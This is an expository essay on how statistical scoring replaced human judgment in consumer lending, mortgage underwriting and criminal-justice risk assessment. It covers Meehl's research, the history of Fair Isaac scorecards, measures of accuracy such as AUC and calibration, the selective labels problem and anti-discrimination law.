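# From human judgment to scoring systems: what credit and criminal justice predict about letting AI decide whom to trust

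## Judgment, scores and what it means to predict trustworthiness

Lenders, parole boards and bail judges have to decide how far to rely on people without knowing how they will behave. For a long time they decided each case at their own discretion. Over the twentieth century, scores replaced part of this judgment. A score is a number computed by a fixed rule from recorded facts about a person, used to rank or estimate the chance of a later event such as default, rearrest or a missed court date. Psychologists call prediction by a rule fitted to past cases "actuarial", after the insurance trade, and prediction by a person who weighs the case "clinical". AI systems now make or advise on many of the same decisions, but the older scores have a longer record, and most of the ideas needed to assess AI systems come from work on those scores.

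### Judging a case and scoring it

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) separates judgmental systems, in which a loan officer decides, from credit-scoring systems, in which a statistical model decides. Both use similar facts, above all the applicant's history with earlier debts, but they combine them differently. The example below applies an invented scorecard, shorter than a real one, to an applicant named Dana.

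| Recorded fact | Points on offer | Dana | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | none 40, one 20, more 0 | one | 20 |
| Years in current job | under one 5, one to five 15, over five 25 | eight | 25 |
| Share of card limits in use | under 30% 30, 30–70% 15, over 70% 0 | 45% | 15 |
| Age of oldest credit account | under two years 5, two to seven 10, over seven 20 | ten years | 20 |
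| Loan applications, past six months | none or one 15, two or three 5, more 0 | two | 5 |
| **Total** | **130 at most** | | **85** |

The lender has set a cut-off of 80, the score at which the prescribed decision changes from refusal to approval. Dana has 85, so the system's recommendation is to approve her. A loan officer who refused her anyway would be overriding that recommendation.

Judgmental lending often works by hurdles, as the Federal Reserve Board explains, and an application that fails at one hurdle may never reach the next. If the first hurdle is a clean payment record, the officer rejects Dana before considering her eight years in the same job. On the scorecard, those years make up for the missed payment. Another officer with different experience might overlook the missed payment, but on the scorecard every applicant with Dana's record gets the same score. Her score would also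 be the same if the missed payment were a clerical error at the credit bureau, which an officer reading the file would have some chance of noticing.

The points in a credit scorecard are based on data from past loans. A model builder takes a sample of past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows, including at least 1,500 defaults by a traditional rule of thumb. A statistical procedure then selects the facts that best separated good loans from bad and gives each a weight. The American company Fair Isaac built its business on such scorecards.

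The lender chooses the cut-off separately from the score. Suppose it had once lent to 1,000 applicants without screening them, and 112 defaulted. It can then work out what would have happened under each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Refused | Defaulters refused | Good borrowers refused (false positives) | Defaulters approved (missed bad risks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| 80 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 32 |
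| 100 | 600 | 104 | 496 | 8 |

Moving the cut-off from 80 to 100 avoids 24 more defaults but turns away 276 more people who would have repaid. If a default costs $5,000 and a good loan earns $500, the move saves $120,000 and loses $138,000, so the lender should stay at 80. If a default costs $6,000, the move saves $144,000 and the lender does better at 100. The lender then refuses Dana, although neither she nor the score has changed.

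Courts must also choose a cutoff, but they have no set monetary values for each kind of mistake. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and whether the cutoff should be lower for violent crimes. They treat this as a normative question. Data on reoffending cannot settle how many harmless people a court should hold to stop one crime.

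### Experts against rules

The argument that rules predict people better than experts do goes back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl collected 16 to 20 studies comparing the two methods, depending on which ones are included. According to extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified the exception as a tie because the original study's statistics were inflated. Meehl was cautious in 1954, since nearly all the studies predicted reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and he thought readers knew too little about how skilled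 the clinicians were.

One of Meehl's cases shows the usual design. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation fitted on an earlier group. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had those two figures plus further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview. The equation's forecasts correlated 0.70 with first-term grades among women and 0.45 among men, compared with 0.69 and 0.35 for the counsellors' forecasts. Meehl saw no significant difference, while Grove and Meehl considered the gap among men real. On either reading, the counsellors' additional information did not visibly improve their accuracy over the equation's.

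In a larger study of 543 students, eleven of fourteen counsellors made less accurate forecasts than an equation, and the other three beat it by margins that chance could explain. Counsellors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, though this result was of borderline significance. Knowing the forecast did help the poor forecasters, who then did as well as the good ones.

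Human judgment seems to go wrong partly in how people combine facts. In another study from Meehl's book, skilled readers of interview records rated separate features of each case, and a crude formula built on their ratings predicted the client's later progress moderately well (a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47). The same readers' direct overall forecasts had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

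*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues forty-six years after the book, pooled existing research on health and human behaviour. According to Grove and Meehl, it covered 136 studies in English, each with at least one human and one mechanical forecast of the same outcome. It excluded studies in which the two methods dealt with different people, and in most of the remaining studies the experts had all the rule's information and more. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate, and they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. An earlier tally by Grove and Meehl counted a difference as a tie if it was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The rule won in 64 studies, the expert won in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight studies that experts won had no evident feature in common, and experience made little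 difference to how well experts did.

So rules seldom lose, and they clearly win in fewer than half of the comparisons. How far this applies to lending is less certain than the size of the literature suggests. In *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas points out that only five of the 136 studies concerned economic outcomes. The rule did better in four of those five, though only marginally in two. He adds that most of the direct evidence on loans came from Fair Isaac, which was selling the scores.

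For crime the evidence is better. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk. It found that risk assessment tools, which score the chance of reoffending or, in other uses, of missing court, predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgment did. The advantage depends on conditions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment in which lay people had matched an algorithm, and again found them about equally accurate. In three other datasets the algorithms predicted better, and the gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right.

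### The broken leg

The standard reply is that an expert may know a decisive fact that the rule leaves out. In Meehl's own example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who then learned that the professor had broken his thigh bone and was in a hip cast would abandon that estimate.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it helps the parole board or the admissions committee. Suppose expert and rule agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts. They score the same on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20, so an expert who was right on more than 10 of the 20 would beat the rule overall. Since the studies show that experts do not beat the rule overall, experts must be wrong at least as often as right when they depart from it. A hip cast is also an unusual kind of fact, because anyone can verify it and everyone knows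 how it affects walking. A parole board member's sense that a prisoner has changed can't be verified by just anyone, and its bearing on reoffending isn't common knowledge.

The argument proves a little less than it seems to, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Experts disagree with a rule either because they have spotted something special about a case or because they weigh the ordinary facts differently from one day to the next. Suppose that 5 of the 20 disagreements are real exceptions, and the expert gets 4 of them right. The other 15 come from inconsistency, and the expert gets 5 of those right. The expert is then right in 9 of the 20 and does worse than the rule, even though overriding it was worthwhile in the real exceptions. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised keeping overrides for clear cases and setting a high bar.

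Lenders examined cases in which loan officers overruled the scoring model, and a few studies found that loans officers granted to applicants below the cut-off tended to perform badly. Rona-Tas finds this unconvincing because these applicants should be compared with those just above the cut-off, who are also worse than average, and because the studies ignored applicants whom officers refused against the model's advice.

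Whether a rule can use what an expert knows often depends on the form the knowledge takes. Hard information, such as Dana's one missed payment, is what a clerk can record as a number or category and pass on without loss. Soft information is difficult to record or transmit. An example is a loan officer's impression, after ten years of visits, that a shopkeeper runs a tight business and would sell his van before missing an instalment. Soft information can sometimes be made usable, and Grove and Meehl note that a formula can include a clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", once somebody has coded it. Coding loses some detail, and whether that detail would have improved the prediction is an empirical question. Some of what a person picks up face to face is not worth having. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention remorse and a gang tattoo as facts that a judge can observe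 but the data omit. They also mention demeanour and the judge's own fatigue, which may sway a decision while revealing little about the defendant.

### How good is a score?

The share of correct predictions is a misleading measure when the bad outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a rule that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who reoffend. Researchers therefore rely on two other measures.

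Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the defendants it gives a 10% risk will reoffend. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad risk gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two defaulters scored 55 and 90 on Dana's scorecard, where low means risky, and three borrowers who repaid scored 70, 85 and 110. The defaulter with 55 ranks as riskier than all three borrowers who repaid, and the defaulter with 90 ranks as riskier than only the one with 110. Four of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

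The example is close to life. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Few validation studies report calibration at all, which is a serious gap, because a score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A tool that told every applicant "11.2%", the default rate among the 1,000 borrowers above, would be perfectly calibrated for that group and could not tell any two of them apart. A tool that doubled everyone's true risk would rank them perfectly well and frighten the lender into refusing too many. (Calibration can also clash with other definitions of fairness between groups.)

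Two scores with the same accuracy may misclassify different people. Rona-Tas ran three common statistical methods on the same set of British loan data. All three classified about half of the borrowers correctly. For 38% of borrowers, whether the classification was correct depended on the method used.

All these figures share a weakness called selective labels, which means that outcomes are known only for people who got the loan or the release. A lender with a cut-off of 80 sees 32 defaults among the 700 applicants it accepts, but it cannot see that 220 of the people it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would return only by releasing him. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data come from the same decision system that the evaluators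 hope to improve.

Missing outcomes can make a score look better than it is, as well as hide its errors. Imagine two defendants with the same score. The judge releases the one whose brother has come to court and promised to drive him to the next hearing, and jails the other. The first man appears at his hearing. An analyst who assumes that the second would have done the same gives the score credit for a release that might have failed. A bank could fill in the missing outcomes by lending to everyone for a while, but that is expensive, and according to Rona-Tas, different people apply once word gets round that the bank has stopped checking.

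### Prediction and character

None of these measures concerns trustworthiness in the ordinary sense of the word. In a 1995 model by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, we judge people's trustworthiness by whether they can do what we rely on them for (ability), wish us well (benevolence) and keep to principles we accept (integrity). A score predicts an event that may have little to do with any of these. Two borrowers might each miss three payments, for example. One lost her job when the local factory closed and sold her car to pay what she could. The other could have paid but guessed that the lender would not sue. Both are recorded as defaults. The difference between them hardly affects the lender's loss, but a judgment of their integrity would depend almost entirely on it.

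Lenders have tended to mix moral judgment with commercial prediction. Banks continued to predict missed payments rather than profit, even though, as Rona-Tas observes, prompt payers are often poor business. About two in five American cardholders cleared their balance each month and so used the card for free. One reason he gives for the banks' choice is that most bankers, like most of the public, thought it wrong not to pay what one owes.

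Applicants, then, probably hear a moral judgment in a refusal, and critics of AI risk scoring have built an argument on this. They say that assessing someone's trustworthiness requires understanding reasons, circumstances and excuses, which a forecast of behaviour leaves out. Yet people refused as "too risky" still take the refusal as a judgment of their character, and resent it most when it is mistaken. They also can't prove it wrong, since someone who never gets the loan cannot repay it, and where one system's output feeds into another, a low score may count against them again. The critics conclude that institutions underestimate the harm done by false positives, and should sometimes extend trust to people below the cut-off to learn who would honour it.

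The point about lost evidence is sound. It is the selective labels problem from the applicant's side. The point about insult is more conjectural. It is based on how people respond to distrust from other people, and a refusal from a loan officer who has met you could well hurt more than one from a formula.

### Why institutions adopt scores

Rona-Tas found that lenders did surprisingly little testing of scores against their own staff before switching to them. This suggests that accuracy was not the main reason they switched, although sellers of scores have preferred that explanation.

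Cost explains more of the adoption of scoring. Developing a scorecard is expensive, but applying it to a few million cases costs little more than applying it to a few hundred, according to the Federal Reserve Board. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Consistent with this, large retail stores and finance companies, which had many small debts to assess, adopted scoring first, while people still judged multimillion-dollar business loans in 2007.

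The historian Theodore Porter offered a different kind of explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials and professions adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their discretion and they are too weak to defend it. A rule lets them attribute a decision to a calculation instead of their own judgment. Among his examples, US Army engineers formalised their cost-benefit calculations when rival agencies and other powerful opponents attacked them, while French state engineers, whose position was more secure, kept more room for judgment. Some features of American lending fit this explanation. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, an industry representative warned that formal criteria would make lending rigid and take away the creditor's choice. The Act and its regulation then gave lenders legal protection against discrimination claims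 if their scoring was statistically sound, and scoring spread quickly. But credit cards were growing in the same years and needed a cheap way to screen applicants, so we cannot tell from the timing whether lenders adopted scoring for Porter's reason or to save money.

An institution that adopted scores to make decisions cheaper or easier to defend in court may have achieved that without predicting any better. So wherever scores replaced or joined human judgment, the first question is whether decisions became more accurate. A good AUC is not enough to show that they did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a tool can predict well and still do no better than judges. Even a tool that beats judges on paper can fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

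The second question is what happened to the expertise of the people who used to decide. Rona-Tas describes banks replacing skilled loan officers with cheaper data processors, and an officer who no longer assesses borrowers may soon be unable to tell a good reason to overrule the score from a hunch. The third is who was held responsible for mistakes. A loan officer who wrongly refused Dana could be identified and answered to a manager. When a lender refuses her because of her score, it can point to standard procedure, and the vendor can point to the lender's choice of cut-off. Dana has no way to show that she would have repaid.

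## Consumer credit: how scorecards replaced the credit department

Before credit scoring, an American who wanted a refrigerator on instalments or a loan of $200 had to satisfy a credit manager. The manager or a clerk asked about the applicant's job, home and other debts, often face to face, and could buy a report on the applicant from the local credit bureau. Bureaus drew on merchants, newspapers and court records, and some collected neighbourhood gossip. The manager tried to judge whether the applicant was organised, mature and responsible, as the historian Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022). Managers could refuse a man they suspected of being an alcoholic. They also refused people for their race or sex, and women for their marital status.

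Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, traces how this system gave way, using trade conferences, congressional hearings and interviews with former employees of Fair Isaac. Credit managers worked partly by rules of thumb called "blackballs", which excluded everyone in a suspect group, and firms disagreed about credit policy. They nevertheless lost remarkably little. National City Bank of New York, which liked to tell people that nobody could lose money on an honest man with a job, lost $9,321 on about $26 million of personal loans in 1934, in the middle of the Depression. (How many honest people with jobs it had turned away is another matter.)

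Losses were low partly because lenders kept judging borrowers after making the loan. Collection staff telephoned people who fell behind, went through their income and expenses with them, and decided whom to press and whom to give more time. Lenders generally assumed that a borrower who missed a payment had fallen ill or lost a job. One banker blamed bad loans on banks' failure to manage them afterward rather than on the decision to lend.

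### Making a scorecard

The economist David Durand used a statistical test to compare good and bad loans in 1941, but banks took little interest. In 1956 William Fair and Earl Isaac left the Stanford Research Institute to apply operations research, a wartime science of improving decisions with data, to civilian business. They wrote to fifty large lenders about a device that would calculate an applicant's odds of defaulting. Only one lender, the finance company American Investment, replied. By 1958 it had one scorecard for the St. Louis area and another for Louisiana, and by 1969 seven scorecards covered its 800 offices.

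Fair Isaac built each scorecard from the lender's own past accounts. Its analysts, who had finished or nearly finished doctorates, picked a few representative branches and drove to them with microfilm cameras. Larry Rosenberger, later the company's chief executive, remembered thinking on his first trip that he had gone to school for 19 years to take pictures of ledger cards. The analysts wanted closed accounts old enough to show both the applicant's circumstances on the day of application and how the loan turned out. They also had to define a "bad" account, which could mean one missed payment, two in a year or three months without paying.

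Local housewives in San Rafael, California, where Fair Isaac was based, coded the pictures at their kitchen tables for 7 to 20 cents a file. The company paid for this as unskilled work, but every lender kept its records differently, and a coder had to decide whether a log of payments amounted to, say, three payments thirty days late. So people who had never met the borrowers put a good deal of judgment into a scorecard before any statistics were applied.

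A computer then compared the good accounts with the bad ones. Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order chain and one of Fair Isaac's main customers, later explained to Congress that home ownership separates the two groups well if 90% of good customers own their homes and only 20% of bad ones do, while sex doesn't help tell them apart if 60% of each group are men. The analysts had no theory of why people default, so they tried whatever facts the files contained. Their statistical method, discriminant analysis, gave few points to a fact that mostly repeated another one.

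Clerks had to add up the points by hand, so the analysts kept each card to ten or twelve questions and avoided multiplication. These rows come from a teaching example that Fair Isaac sent its customers in 1977.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Years in job | under 1: 35; 1 to 4.5: 30; 4.5 to 12.4: 38; 12.5 or more, or retired: 52 |
| Finance company loans | any: 0; none: 22 |
| Bank accounts | none: 10; savings only: 20; checking only: 28; both: 34 |
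| Worst credit bureau rating | two or more bad marks: −40; one: −13; no rating: 5; no bad marks: 16 |

The scorecard gives more points to an applicant who started her job six months ago than to one who has held hers for three years. An analyst who trusted the data had no reason to remove that rule, though a credit manager would have been unlikely to invent it.

The last step was to choose a cut-off, the lowest score at which the lender would approve an applicant. Fair Isaac usually scaled its scores so that every 20 points doubled the odds of repayment. On one scale from the 1970s, ten borrowers repaid for each one who defaulted among those scoring 200 to 219, twenty among those scoring 220 to 239, and 160 among those scoring 280 or above. A lender could start with a cut-off that approved as many people as before and expect fewer defaults, or choose one that kept the old default rate and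 approve more people.

A scorecard was valid only for the lender whose files were used to build it, and sometimes only for one kind of loan. Montgomery Ward used 26 of them. A bank in Dallas was surprised to find that its credit card scorecard did not separate good customers from bad ones in another of its lending schemes. The old files recorded how people had behaved under one lender's terms, with that lender's collectors telephoning them, but the scorecard listed only facts about the applicant. Poon argues from this that an early score measured the risk of one application to one lender and was not yet a property of the person.

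### What the credit staff lost and kept

Lenders had good reasons to doubt scorecards. Defaults were a small part of their costs, far less than the cost of handling so many small loans, and a scorecard cost about $32,000 in 1976. It also depended on old records, which lenders had started throwing away to save money. In 1958 a Chicago banker joked that knowing how many borrowers were left-handed might be interesting but was no help when a customer left for California with the car.

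Fair Isaac could not put a dollar value on the benefit of a scorecard. One analyst told Poon that in five years there he had only seen the company express it in numbers of bad cases. Lenders found a saving they could count more persuasive, and the company provided one by rearranging the scorecard so that the clerk scored the application form first. If the subtotal was very high or very low, the lender could decide without a credit bureau report, which cost about $1.25. It bought reports only for the applicants in between.

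None of this showed that scorecards chose borrowers better than credit managers did. Rona-Tas points out that a 1979 article, often cited as evidence that scoring is more accurate, conceded that nobody had reported a study comparing the two methods.

Branch staff kept part of their old job. Clerks still asked the familiar questions, but now looked up the points for each answer on a scorecard. Fair Isaac advised them not to reveal the points in case applicants changed their answers. Collectors still pursued debts, and officers could override the scorecard. But branch staff no longer made the ordinary credit decisions, so they lost the daily practice of making them.

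Part of that expertise passed to the model builders, who decided which accounts counted as bad, how to group the answers and how to handle gaps in the files. The rest passed to the executives who set credit policy. Before scoring, head office had to tell dozens of branches to cut losses, then wait to see how each manager interpreted the instruction. Now it could raise the cut-off by 20 points and know roughly what would follow. The lender also no longer lost a manager's experience when he or she retired.

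Centralised data made it possible to test a prejudice that a branch manager could have just acted on, although the test had a weakness. Around 1970 an executive at Household Finance, which recorded applicants' race, told Fair Isaac that a black man was less likely to repay than a white man in the same circumstances. Isaac's team built one set of scorecards with race and one without, and the results were practically identical. But as Poon notes, Household had already chosen the people in the sample. If its staff had approved black applicants only if their records were unusually strong, equal repayment would not show how those they refused would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem again. Household also admitted to the Senate that an experimental scoring guide, which it dropped in 1970, had given applicants different points depending on their race.

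### Why a law about individuals favoured a formula

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbade lenders to consider an applicant's sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. One of the cases before it was that of a Mr Brown, a retired man in New Jersey with an income of more than $14,000 a year, $50,000 in securities and an apartment he owned outright. A bank had invited him to apply for a credit card and then turned him down, apparently because he was retired. He wrote that he could do without the card but minded the suggestion that he was unreliable.

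Supporters of the Act wanted lenders to judge people like Mr Brown individually. Leonor Sullivan, who chaired the House hearings, said that a lender should consider the individual's creditworthiness and not loss statistics for a class of debtors, which are nearly all that a scorecard contains. Montgomery Ward replied that its cards placed each applicant in many classes at once and never refused anyone on a single fact. At a Senate hearing in the late 1970s Fair went further, saying that lenders should be free to use even race if it improved the prediction. He argued that removing facts from the card would only make it less accurate, and that if Congress wanted to favour women, it should openly order lenders to approve 1% or 10% more of them, which anyone could check.

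Fair lost that argument, but the law helped his business. Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's rules under the Act, recognised scoring systems that were "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system had to rest on data about good and bad applicants from a reasonably recent period and serve the lender's legitimate business interests. The lender had to validate it by accepted statistical methods and recheck it periodically. A lender could borrow a system, but had to test it on its own customers once it had enough of them. A qualifying system could also give points for age as long as it did not mark down the elderly, whereas a loan officer relying on personal judgment could not count age directly.

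The greater advantage of scorecards was that they gave lenders evidence to use in court. Under a test that Congress borrowed from employment law, a practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it hit a protected group harder, unless the lender showed that it was related to creditworthiness. A lender with a scorecard could bring figures on defaults, while a lender without one had to rely on its credit manager's experience. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine advised any bank that made many consumer loans to start scoring, "fast, and well".

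The documents in Poon suggest that the rules gave banks some protection against discrimination suits, but not the immunity that Rona-Tas describes. The same magazine warned that a badly designed scorecard could itself lead to a lawsuit, and a Federal Reserve attorney wrote soon afterwards that almost everything about how the Act applied to scoring remained unsettled. Scoring did let a lender show that it had applied the same rule to every applicant. In 1997 the regulator of national banks accepted that two applicants with different scores were not in the same position, so a lender that relied only on scores could treat them differently. It added that its examiners would pay particular attention to overrides. An officer who approved someone below the cut-off because she knew his circumstances might now have to explain why she had not done the same for others.

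### What a refusal notice tells the applicant

The Act also required lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Lenders came to send up to four "reason codes", each a short standard phrase for a factor on the scorecard. Poon suggests that this is why model builders have kept to ten or twelve factors even though computers could handle hundreds.

Suppose Dana, who has 85 points, applies to a lender with a cut-off of 100. One common way to choose the reasons is to list the factors that lost the applicant the most points. Dana lost 20 for the missed payment, 15 for the share of her card limits in use and 10 for recent loan applications, so her notice gives those reasons in that order. All three are true, but she can do nothing about the first except wait, while paying her cards down to below 30% of their limits would bring her the 15 points she needs. She can't tell this from the notice, which gives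 neither the points nor her distance from the cut-off. But if the missed payment is a clerical error, the first reason is very useful, because having the error corrected would raise her score to 105 and get her the loan.

The reason given for a refusal can also be bad advice. On the 1977 card, an applicant who has been in her job for three years may learn that she fell short on length of employment. She will probably conclude that she should stay in the job, but that won't raise her score for another year and a half, and she would have scored higher in her first few months there. Rona-Tas points out that refused applicants want to know what they did and what to do differently, while a scorecard contains only correlations. A credit manager could have given a proper explanation, although one who had refused a woman because she was divorced had little incentive to do so.

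### One score for every lender

In the early 1980s Fair Isaac began to build scorecards from credit bureau records alone. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, describes how lenders used them to pick people for credit card offers, including people who had never applied to them. The company then built scorecards from a bureau's general files instead of data on one lender's customers. In 1989 it released a general score that any lender could buy, and by 1991 it had a version at each of the three national bureaus, scaled so that the same number meant the same risk at all three. Mortgage lenders began using the score in 1995.

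The general score helped new and small lenders. Fair Isaac used to tell a lender without old files to get some experience first, but such a lender could now rank applicants from the day it opened. However, the score summarized how people had repaid lenders in general, and included nothing from the lender's own collectors or the terms of its own loans. As Poon argues, using the same score across lenders also made risk look like a personal quality, when it had earlier depended on who was lending.

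Large banks depended less on the bureau score because they combined it with models of their own. An analyst at Citibank told Poon that a bank of that size, with well-trained staff, could probably build the tools itself. A small lender that relied on the bought score had much less to check it against. Some soft information had already disappeared when the bureaus computerised in the 1960s and 1970s. Memory was scarce, and according to Marketplace the bureaus kept facts such as the number of credit cards a person had and dropped impressions of how responsible the person seemed. Not all of this was a loss, given where some of those impressions came from.

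The change was worse for people with errors on file. A mistake in one shop's ledger had mattered mainly at that shop, but a mistake in a bureau's record lowered the score that every lender bought from that bureau. The Federal Reserve Board explains how such mistakes arise. By 2007 each national bureau had records on perhaps 1.5 billion accounts, belonging to about 225 million people, from more than 30,000 sources that reported voluntarily. Some reports came with a wrong Social Security number or none, so the bureaus had to match them by names and addresses, which change when people marry or move. Each bureau had its own matching rules, and the same person could have a different record at each.

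With scoring, borrowers had to do most of the work of spotting mistakes. Since a 2003 amendment, they have been able to get a free copy of their record from each bureau once a year. It also became harder to tell who was at fault, because a creditor might have reported a payment incorrectly or a bureau might have attached it to the wrong person.

### The Federal Reserve's study

In 2003 Congress asked for a study of how credit scoring affected the availability and cost of credit, and whether it harmed particular groups. Credit bureau records do not contain race, ethnicity or sex, so economists at the Federal Reserve Board matched about 300,000 anonymous records with data from the Social Security Administration. They compared people's scores with their later repayment. They also built their own scoring model, since the commercial formulas were secret.

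In every major group, people with higher scores defaulted less often. But average scores differed widely between groups, and were lower for black and Hispanic people than for white and Asian people. Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than their scores predicted, and recent immigrants defaulted less often than theirs predicted. The immigrants' short American credit histories made them resemble young borrowers, who repay less well on average.

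The economists also tested whether facts in the credit record were acting as proxies for race. They re-estimated their model so that its weights could not reflect racial differences, and the scores hardly changed. They did find a limited proxy effect for age. The result for race is reassuring about the weights, but the gap in average scores remains. A lender that applies one cut-off to everyone will still refuse a larger share of black applicants, whose weaker records may partly reflect a history of lower incomes or worse access to credit.

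The Federal Reserve Board concluded that scoring made each application so cheap to assess that lenders very likely could not have offered so many small loans at such low rates without it. That is plausible, but the effect of scoring is hard to separate from other changes, because computers became cheaper, the credit bureaus went national and demand for credit grew over the same years.

The study did not settle whether scores judge borrowers better than credit managers did. The economists had no record of what a loan officer would have decided about the same people, and because of selective labels, they could observe repayment only for people who had received credit. They also left the accuracy of bureau records to the Federal Trade Commission, so their results don't show how many low scores belonged to people with someone else's missed payments on file.

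## Mortgages: automated underwriting and the 2008 crisis

Mortgage lenders adopted scoring decades after finance companies did. In the early 1990s, underwriters still checked each application against written guidelines. When interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, so many homeowners tried to refinance that the average loan took two months to close. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had also suggested that lenders discriminated against minority applicants, and policymakers called for a more objective method. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) cites both pressures as reasons for automating underwriting.

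All three worked at Freddie Mac. Congress had chartered Freddie Mac and its rival, Fannie Mae, to buy mortgages from lenders. The two companies pooled the loans into securities, which they guaranteed and sold to investors, a process called securitization. A lender that sold its loans could lend the money again, but it had to assess borrowers by the buyer's rules. When both companies endorsed Fair Isaac's general bureau score (the FICO score) in 1995, most of the industry followed.

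### What the software did

Research by the two companies had found that a very small group of borrowers, those scoring 620 or less, accounted for about half of eventual defaults. In 1995 Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter, quoted in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011), on how closely to review borrowers with different scores. For borrowers above 660, the lender needed to do only a "basic" review. Between 620 and 660, it had to examine the whole credit history. Below 620, it had to look in particular detail and treat the score as a strong sign that the borrower lacked "willingness to repay", although a low score can also result from bad luck. The letter did not make 620 a minimum, and both companies went on buying loans below it.

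In the same year Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, an automated underwriting program. Fannie Mae's version was Desktop Underwriter. The lender entered facts such as the borrower's credit score, the loan amount relative to the home's value, and the borrower's debts relative to income. Within minutes the program returned "accept" or "approve" for a good risk and "caution" or "refer" for a doubtful one, but never "reject". The program's estimate of risk changed smoothly with the score, but extra rules applied below 620, so a borrower at 620 was clearly more likely to get an "accept" than a similar one at 619.

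An "accept" usually ended the assessment. After a "caution", an underwriter could assess the application manually, as before, by asking about irregular income, savings and why the borrower had fallen behind on payments, and perhaps by meeting the borrower to judge character. The lender could then approve the loan and still sell it.

Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in 1995 and, by late 2003, that many applications a day. Fannie Mae estimated that automated underwriting saved up to $1,500 a loan. Some of the saving came from checking less. In *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, Fishelson-Holstine (2004), Fair Isaac's head of research, explains that if a borrower had a high score, a lender might accept a wage statement without verifying income, or have the appraiser drive past the house instead of inspecting it. A manager at Compass Bank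 in Alabama said in American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring* that underwriters no longer had to look at every file as closely if the score was good enough.

As supporters argued, this left underwriters free for the difficult cases, where lenders most needed their skill. But lenders now also used the score to choose which borrowers to look at closely. It was designed to predict trouble over two years, while a mortgage can last thirty. Freddie Mac's own researchers had found that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter over three to five years.

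### Freddie Mac's test against human underwriters

Unlike the early sellers of scorecards, Freddie Mac compared its product with the people it was replacing. Gates and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Gates, Perry and Zorn took nearly 1,000 loans that one large lender had made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing scheme. Human underwriters had already graded each loan. The researchers ran the loans through the 1995 version of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind on payments.

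| Software | Underwriters | Share of loans | Rate of 90-day delinquency (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| accept | caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| caution | accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| caution | caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right. Overall, the loans the underwriters had marked "accept" went bad slightly more often than average (1.03 times the average rate), and those they had marked "caution" slightly less often (0.96 times), so their grades did not help tell good loans from bad. Loans the software marked "caution" went bad nearly eight times as often as those it accepted.

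The sample is small, though, and Freddie Mac was testing its own product. The test also has a selective labels problem, because it includes only loans the lender had made. The applicants whom underwriters refused are missing, and someone may have had a good reason for approving the ones marked "caution". The test shows that the software ranked borrowers better among those the underwriters had approved, but not how many bad risks the underwriters had kept out.

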